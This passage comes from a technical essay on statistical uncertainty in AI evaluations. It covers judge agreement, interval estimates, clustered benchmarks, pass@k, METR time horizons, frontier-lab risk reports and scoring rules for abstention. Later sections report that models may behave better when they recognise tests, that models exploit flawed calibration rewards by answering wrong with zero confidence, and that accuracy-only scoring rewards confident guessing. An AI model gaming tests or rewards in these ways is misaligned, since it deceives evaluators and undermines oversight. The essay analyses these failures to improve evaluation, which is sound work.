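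Developers must also decide how to compare the judge with several raters. Hard agreement checks whether the judge's majority label matches the raters' majority label. Distributional agreement compares the share of raters who chose each label with the share of judge runs that did, for example using the KL divergence. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic. A judge that calls it toxic in 99% of runs passes the hard test, while one that calls it toxic in 45% of runs fails. Yet the KL divergence from the human shares is 1.18 for the first judge and 0.05 for the second. Distributional agreement is better when a developer needs to know how divided people are, but it can't correct the flaws in forced-choice data. In the table above, judge B matches the forced-choice shares exactly and still makes the wrong decision.

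The paper measures a judge's performance in two uses. For content filtering, it measures how often the judge and the human ratings lead to the same decision. For prevalence estimation, it measures the difference between the judge's and the human estimates of how much content is toxic. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it wrongly flags 10% of comments and wrongly clears another 10%, its prevalence estimate is exactly right even though a fifth of its decisions are wrong.

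The first version of the paper used five commercial models to rate toxicity in Civil Comments, a set of online comments, and found that the usual validation method chose a much worse judge than the alternative. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extended the tests to nine models and 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the judges chosen by forced-choice validation performed 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The theory treats people's response sets as the correct answer, so this gap matters to developers who want to act on what people find reasonable. A developer who only wants to predict which option people would pick under forced choice has less reason to change methods.

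Response sets are easy to collect in a new study, since raters can tick more than one box. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option also works if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Existing datasets are harder to fix because they mostly contain forced choices. A developer has to estimate how many raters who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic".

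### Which reports of judge uncertainty are worth having

Repeated runs are most useful when a single verdict has consequences, such as blocking a response or deciding between two nearly tied models. Even then, a few runs are weak evidence that the judge is consistent. If a judge gives the same verdict five times, the 95% interval for the chance that the next run will differ still extends above 40%. A report should state the number of runs, because more runs will find more items on which the judge gives different verdicts.

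Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for every published leaderboard result, but for comparing models, the money would usually be better spent on more prompts. With the Gemini figures above, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.24 percentage points after one run on 500 prompts. Running the judge five times on each prompt lowers this only to 2.15, while spreading the same number of judgments over 2,500 different prompts lowers it to 1.00. New prompts do add to the cost, because the models have to answer them. The most useful confidence interval for a leaderboard comes from resampling the prompts and comparing the two models on the same ones.

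Bias needs different checks. Swapping the order of the responses requires one extra judgment per pair, and adding a second judge from another company shows whether a ranking depends on the first. Norman and colleagues also recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, which tests correctness.

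When a judge's scores determine whether something passes, the report should include the judge's average error against human scores on similar material, measured again whenever the judge changes. For subjective criteria, it should also include results from several raters per item, with ties and response sets kept. Reliability between runs is the least informative measure on its own, and by that measure Qwen3-8B would have been the best judge that Norman and colleagues tested.

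## Pass/fail evaluations and the risk they hide

An evaluation can hide uncertainty even when every verdict in it is correct. Evaluators usually test a model once on each prompt, average the results across prompts, and compare that average with a pass mark to decide the outcome. A report of "90%, passed" doesn't show whether a second run would give the same result, whether a few prompts caused all the failures, or how likely it is that the model's true average is below the pass mark.

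### The margin around a pass rate

If a model passes 90 of 100 independent test items, its observed pass rate $\hat p$ is 0.9. The usual 95% interval assumes that an average of many independent results is roughly normal, which the central limit theorem guarantees for large samples:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This gives 84% to 96%. But when a model passes every item, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero, and so is the margin of error. After 30 passes in 30 attempts, the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

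The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate $p$ instead of the observed one. It keeps every $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

After 30 passes in 30, the interval includes a true rate of 90%, which is 0.10 from the observed rate and within the limit of 0.107, but excludes 85%, which is 0.15 away and beyond its limit of 0.128. The exact interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower bound here is the pass rate at which 30 straight passes would have a 2.5% chance, or $0.025^{1/30} = 0.884$.

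| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% |
| 300 of 300 | 100% to 100% | 98.7% to 100% | 98.8% to 100% |

A model that fails 1% of the time can still complete 300 attempts without a failure, with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about one time in 20. In general, $n$ attempts without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

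Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small benchmarks with known pass rates and counted how often different types of 95% interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer items. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95%. Small samples are common because expert-written tests are expensive. FrontierMath, for example, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

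The drop from 95% to 92.5% is an average over true pass rates from 0 to 100%, and it understates the problem for safety tests, where rates are usually near one end. If the true failure rate is 1% and the test has 100 items, the normal interval contains that rate only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests have no failures. The Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time.

The Bayesian method starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. After $S$ passes in $N$ attempts, the plausible rates follow a $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+N-S)$ distribution. The method can also estimate the probability that one model is better than another. If one passes 45 of 50 items and the other passes 40 of a different 50, the probability that the first is better is about 91%. The simulations gave this method some advantage because they drew the true rates from the uniform distribution it assumes. When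 Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions, its coverage generally still matched or beat that of the normal approximation. With thousands of items, the choice of formula makes little difference.

### These questions, or questions like them

Evaluations that report an interval also need to state which quantity it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions).

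Let $p_i$ be a model's chance of passing question $i$, and let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of those chances across questions. With $k$ attempts at each of $n$ questions, the squared standard errors are

$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nk} \qquad\qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nk}$$

where the bar denotes an average over questions. Repeated attempts shrink only the part that comes from chance within a question.

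Real agents show both kinds of variation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by an organisation that tests AI agents, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. It always failed another third, and its results varied on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task in that last group, a test of 100 such tasks would have these standard errors:

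| Attempts per task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 4.2 points |

Making ten times as many attempts measures accuracy on these 100 tasks precisely but adds little information about other tasks. With one attempt per task, the textbook formula gives an uncertainty of 5.0 points, which is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

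Keller and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, while the estimates barely changed. The method requires extra assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine. The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can also change a conclusion, because some pairs of models differ significantly in the first but not the second.

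The mixed models also distinguish results that look the same as pass rates. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. One task asks about a small table of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. NIST reports that repeated attempts at the same question gave more consistent results on the penguin task, but that results varied more from one penguin question to the next. To better estimate generalized accuracy, an evaluator would gain more from adding questions on the penguin task and from repeating questions on the fallacies task.

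### Test items that share a source

All these formulas treat test items as independent, but many benchmarks take several items from one source, such as a reading passage, a software project or a template with different numbers filled in. If a model fails one item from a template, it will probably fail the others too. With $m$ items per source and a correlation of $\rho$ between items from the same source, the variance of the average grows by the design effect:

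$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems built from templates. A small Qwen mathematics model answered sets of 100 problems, with the number of templates varying from set to set.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
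|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula uses only the score and the number of problems. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so 100 problems, ten from each of ten templates, have a design effect of 7.7 and estimate the score about as precisely as 13 independent problems would.

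Drawing items from the same source reduces precision less when those items differ more from one another. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between results on tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects, rather than at random from all 12, raised the standard deviation of the average score by about a quarter, so the 40 tasks gave about as precise an estimate as 26 random ones.

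The usual correction estimates the variation between sources from the test results themselves, which works badly with few sources. On ten GSM-Symbolic templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. With one SWE-bench project, there was nothing to resample, and the intervals never contained the true score. Qiu instead used the correlation from earlier results, on other questions or other systems, to widen the ordinary interval. The widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time on the concentrated tests. So a team with a small benchmark can use old evaluations to estimate the correlation, provided that the new model's results cluster similarly.

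Hierarchical models give each group its own success rate and assume that these rates come from a common distribution. The estimate for a small group therefore relies partly on data from the others. If the other categories count as much as ten test items with a pass rate of 80%, a category with three passes in three gets an estimate of $(8+3)/(10+3)$, or 85%, instead of 100%. A category with 30 passes in 30 gets 95%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of this type had the right coverage at every sample size. But that model also matched the process that generated the data, which an evaluator can't count on.

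*HiBayES*, software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), fits such models to evaluation results. For one language model tested on benchmarks of very different sizes, it avoided the inflated differences that conventional tests can produce. When comparing two language models across several subjects, it found much the same differences as conventional tests but gave a fuller account of the uncertainty in each. On GAIA, a benchmark for agents, many tasks were either always or never solved. A statistical model that let the success rate vary from task to task fitted these results better than one that did not, and showed that greater reasoning effort helped some of the four language models tested. Because the language models' true abilities are unknown, these three cases show that the method can handle awkward data, but not that its estimates are more accurate.

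### Scores for several attempts

Evaluators who run a model several times per problem often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on $c$ of $n$ attempts, the standard estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts chosen at random from the $n$ include a success. Two successes in ten attempts give a pass@5 of 78%.

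*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of a model's average success rate and an interval around it. Evaluators would add attempts until the intervals were narrow enough, and would call two models different only if their intervals did not overlap. On recent mathematics competitions such as AIME, this method produced steadier rankings than pass@k with fewer attempts.

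The steadier rankings may come from measuring average success instead of pass@k, rather than from the Bayesian method. With a uniform prior, the estimate for a problem solved $c$ times in $n$ attempts is $(c+1)/(n+2)$. If every model gets the same number of attempts, this ranks models in exactly the same order as average success, which is easier to estimate than pass@k for larger $k$. The prior still helps with the intervals, especially when a model always or never succeeds. For two equally precise estimates, the rule about overlap requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary 95% test does.

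Average success can't replace pass@k when someone will get several attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, but with eight attempts per problem the first solves 99.6% of them. Eight attempts may be realistic for a coding assistant whose user can run the tests, and they are also realistic for an attacker who keeps resubmitting a harmful request.

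Intervals for pass@k are harder to get right. Qiu's correction worked for single attempts, but its 95% intervals for pass@16 on ten templates contained the true score only 76% of the time.

### Even and concentrated risk

Very different models can have the same average failure rate. The three models in the table below each fail 1% of single attempts. The other columns show the share of prompts on which at least one attempt fails.

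| Where the failures come from | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One prompt in ten fails 10% of the time | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One prompt in 100 always fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per prompt can't distinguish these models, however many prompts it includes, but they need different fixes. When the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, a developer can look for them and fix them, but anyone who finds one first can use it every time. When the risk is spread evenly, a persistent user has a good chance of getting a harmful answer to almost any request, so limiting retries or filtering the model's outputs would help more than looking for bad prompts.

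A second attempt at each prompt helps show whether the risk of failure is concentrated in a few prompts or spread evenly across all of them. In a test of 1,000 prompts with a 1% failure rate, both attempts should fail on about ten prompts if the risk is fully concentrated, and on an average of 0.1 if it is even.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes the largest claims for repeated sampling in safety tests. Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at the same temperature. With three runs per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 runs, Gemma failed on 19.5% of responses and GPT-OSS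 on 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that models with similar benchmark scores can pose quite different risks.

The number of samples cannot explain that gap. Three attempts and 100 attempts on the same prompts have the same expected average, and more attempts only make the estimate more precise. The scoring gives half a point to a response that neither refuses nor does clear harm, so the long test's results correspond to scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. With 270 responses per model in the short test, chance would rarely move a score by more than about 0.03, but the differences are 0.10 and 0.06. Something else probably changed between the two tests, perhaps the way the judge applied its criteria.

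What counts as a failure also matters a great deal here:

| Label | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| No explicit refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Incoherent | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| All failures | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Most of Gemma's failures were responses without an explicit refusal, which under the judge's instructions included even safe, academic answers to harmful requests. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS when all the labels count, 4.3 times as often when only harmful responses count, and 11.4 times as often when harmful responses and missing refusals count but gibberish does not. A single language model assigned all the labels, and repetition does not remove a judge's errors, as the previous section explained.

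Broadwater also converts the rates into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. These figures apply only to requests like those in the test, which are far more dangerous than ordinary traffic. They also come from just 90 prompts. If Gemma gave almost the same response each time a prompt was repeated, its 9,000 responses would provide little more information than 90, and the margin of error on its 19.5% would be about eight percentage points.

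Repeated sampling found failures on more prompts and in more categories than the short test had. Some increase was inevitable because 100 attempts offer more chances to fail than three, but the additional failures are still useful to know about. A single average over all responses would hide them, and a developer needs to know which prompts fail occasionally to tell whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few prompts.

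### Choosing a pass mark

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) asks whether people would still ignore uncertainty when making decisions, even if they had well-calibrated statistics. A pass mark encourages people to ignore uncertainty because scores as close as 89% and 91% can receive opposite verdicts.

If the mark is 90 passes out of 100 items, a model with a true pass rate of 85% will pass the evaluation about 10% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 95% will fail it about 1% of the time. Raising the mark to 93 changes these error rates to 1% and 13%. With the same 100 items, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Retesting until a model passes is worse still, because the weaker model has about a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten fresh tests with a mark of 90.

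The right balance depends on the costs. Let $q$ be the probability, given the test results, that the model's true failure rate is above an acceptable limit. Let $C_{\text{pass}}$ be the cost of wrongly passing a model and $C_{\text{fail}}$ the cost of wrongly failing one. Passing the model has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{pass}}$, and failing it has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{fail}}$. Passing is therefore the better choice when

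$$q < \frac{C_{\text{fail}}}{C_{\text{pass}} + C_{\text{fail}}}$$

The table applies this rule to an acceptable failure rate of 1%, with independent attempts and a uniform prior.

| Cost of wrongly passing, relative to wrongly failing | Pass if $q$ is below | Attempts needed with no failures | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 68 | 167 |
| 19 times | 5% | 298 | 472 |
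| 99 times | 1% | 458 | 661 |

Sixty-eight clean attempts justify passing the model if a wrong pass is as bad as a wrong fail, but they are far too few if a wrong pass is 99 times as bad. The uniform prior is pessimistic here, because it makes a failure rate above 1% almost certain before the test. A team with good evidence from earlier tests could justify fewer attempts, but it would have to defend that evidence.

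If each failure does the same amount of harm, the payoff is linear in the failure rate, so the developer needs only the mean rate to decide whether to release the model. After 300 attempts without a failure, a uniform prior gives a mean failure rate of $1/302$, or 0.33%. The developer can multiply that by the number of requests and the harm per failure, then compare the result with the benefit of release. The probability that the failure rate exceeds a limit matters when harm rises sharply above that limit, or when a safety policy requires new protections there.

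### One point on a success curve

METR's time horizon is a well-known example of a single number that stands for a range of abilities. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to $t$, the time a human expert needs for a task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

The constant $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate $p$, the horizon is $h\,(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$. Values of $h = 12$ hours and $\beta = 0.6$ roughly reproduce METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026:

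| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 99% | 20 seconds |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 20% | 121 hours |

The top and bottom rows extend the curve beyond what the data can support. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and none of its tasks in March lasted more than 30 hours. But the table shows how much the horizon depends on choosing a 50% success rate. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a high success rate. Someone worried about misuse may care more about a low one, since an attacker can try again.

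The 50% horizon is uncertain. METR first estimated it at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which reduced the upper bound from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR measured how long humans took for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

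In March, METR (2026) tested how much other reasonable choices would have changed the results. METR computes its intervals by resampling groups of tasks, then tasks, then attempts, and they often extend by a factor of two in either direction.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Different shapes of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5% to 10% for most models |
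| Correcting for errors in human task times | About 30% lower for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Most of these changes stay within the intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. However, the intervals don't account for errors in human task times. Many of the changes also lower the 50% horizon of recent models, so they would not cancel out.

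When METR altered Opus 4.6's data to count it as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the model's estimated success on long tasks and therefore its headline 50% horizon.

These intervals could easily affect a decision. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once a model's 50% horizon passes 16 hours. A model with an estimate of 12 hours is below that threshold, but if its interval runs from six to 24 hours, there is about a 21% chance that its true horizon is above 16 hours. Under the cost rule, the developer should add the safeguards if missing a model that has passed the threshold would be more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

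*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the older set. Long tasks are expensive to create and time, so the estimates tend to be least reliable for the most capable models, where a safety threshold is most likely to matter.

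### Verdicts about catastrophic risk

Developers cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe by counting catastrophes in a test, so they combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement, which they may state in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its main claims, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known misalignment "low".

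Anyone weighing a verdict such as "very unlikely" against the stakes needs to know what range of probabilities each term covers. "Very unlikely" could justify releasing a model if it means one in 10,000 but not if it means one in 20.

Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Anthropic bases its judgment that such misalignment is "very unlikely" on four arguments, each of which alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They cover experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question and the company's alignment tests. Suppose the odds of safety start even and each argument triples them. If the four are independent, the odds become 81 to 1 and the risk is about 1%. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as that the models behave normally under observation, they count as one argument and the risk is 25%.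 The real figures could be quite different, but the gap between these two results comes entirely from how much the arguments overlap, as with reward models that share their errors.

In October, METR reviewed the August report's case on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, which was their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing.

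Doubt about whether an assessment would detect high risk is different from doubt about sampling. Say there is a 10% chance before the assessment that the risk is high, and the assessment correctly reports low risk in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If it would wrongly report low risk in 10% of cases where the risk is high, a report of low risk reduces the chance of high risk from 10% to 1.2%. If it would do so in 80% of those cases, an identical report reduces the chance only to 8.6%.

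If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, even 10,000 attempts without a failure can show only that its failure rate is low under test conditions. Adding test items wouldn't fix this, just as rerunning a biased judge doesn't remove its bias. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its own assessment, along with the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She also argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

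A developer can test detection directly by building models with known faults and checking whether the assessment finds them. If it finds the faults in all 30 such models, the interval for its detection rate runs from 88% to 100%, as it would for any other result of 30 out of 30. That interval applies only to faults like the ones the developer thought to create.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about how much the evidence supports a verdict, and about which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic's February report argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepts that the risk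 from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is meant to come before anyone is sure of the danger, and a false alarm should do much less harm than a missed warning, so a plausible crossing may be reason enough to act.

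## Right-or-wrong scoring and the model's own confidence

Marking answers as right or wrong also affects how models behave, because developers choose and train models by their scores. Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a confident wrong answer. An answer also gets the same score whether the model was 95% sure of it or guessed.

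### Why guessing pays

Let $p$ be the chance that a model's best answer is correct. Answering has an expected score of $p$, and abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero, and no worse when $p$ is zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on multiple-choice questions, guessing is better even for a model that knows nothing, because a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time.

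*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, uses this argument to explain why models still hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods). It surveyed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

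In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. If the scoring deducted even a tenth of a point per error, GPT-5-mini would score higher. When both models were prompted to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that prompt came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

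Agents face the same incentive. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of a database task with a missing record number. An agent that guesses the number correctly gets the same score as one that checks it first, and checking uses steps the agent may need to finish the task.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining still scores 0. Answering now has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$, which is above zero only when

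$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

For a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold $t$, the right-hand side must equal $t$, which gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a misprint.) Giving $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

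Some evaluations already use such penalties. Kalai and colleagues cite the net score in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, subtracts four points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes the traditional exam rule of subtracting $1/(N-1)$ on a question with $N$ options. With four options the threshold is 25%, so the rule removes the reward for blind guessing but still rewards any guess that is better than chance. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Australian clinical policy, counts correct answers, refusals and confident errors separately. It uses the rate of confident errors as its main safety measure, but its primary score is still accuracy.

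The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but one about a lift's weight limit could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

They tested how this would affect the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. The table shows SimpleQA scores with and without it.

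| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. With the penalty, it helped every model. It also helped when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models, so the penalty alone is enough to make the safeguard worthwhile. Telling the models about the penalty made them guess more selectively, even without the safeguard. Grok 4's score, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

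Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard raised accuracy by one or two points when the stated penalty was zero. But for that case they used a different procedure, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. The gain shows the value of a second attempt, and a developer could also get it under ordinary scoring.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

The four frontier models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

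Smaller models may hardly use the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than a percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

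The models probably abstained far too often. When the prompt required an answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of questions, so at a 91% abstention rate they withheld many correct answers. Their decisions were also inconsistent. Without the added line, one model's decisions on up to 40% of questions did not fit any fixed estimate of its chances of being right. For example, it would decline at a low threshold but answer at a higher one.

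Moon then told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Their failure to follow the rule therefore can't be due only to misjudging how likely they are to be right.

A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model by estimating the chance that each answer is correct and showing only answers above the threshold. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers shown. But the estimate can be less reliable on questions that differ from those used to calibrate it. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, at 75% the external threshold scored worse than the "I abstain" instruction.

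### A training reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which creates the same incentive to guess. It also doesn't reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but less so afterwards.

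Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer. Their reward subtracts the squared error of that confidence, which is the Brier score, from the reward for correctness:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

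$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model can affect the last term only through $q$, and that term is zero when $q = p$, so honest confidence is optimal. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For two answers with a 70% and a 40% chance of being correct, the expected rewards with honest confidence are 0.49 and 0.16. Claiming certainty lowers them to 0.40 and −0.20.

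Without the separate reward for correctness, a model that reported its confidence honestly would get an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$. It could then get the best possible reward, zero, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward, the model learned to produce empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

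The weight on the squared error matters too. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that multiplying the squared error by any number above 1 can make a deliberate error score higher than an honest attempt. If the multiplier is 2, the expected reward for honest confidence is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A model would then do better to give a wrong answer with zero confidence to every question it expects to fail. They found that models trained on real datasets learn to exploit such rewards on some questions.

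The logarithmic score has a similar flaw. When it is added to the reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below about 65%. In Damani and colleagues' toy task, a model had to predict random draws from five options, and training with this reward led it to give an invalid answer almost every time. On ordinary questions, the same reward did not cause this collapse, but accuracy was slightly lower than with the squared error.

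Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging the penalty $t/(1-t)$ over many thresholds produces rewards that a model can't exploit in this way. Damani and colleagues' reward is one of them. Imagine drawing a threshold at random, with density $2(1-t)$, and counting the model as having answered only if its stated confidence exceeds $t$. A correct answer then earns

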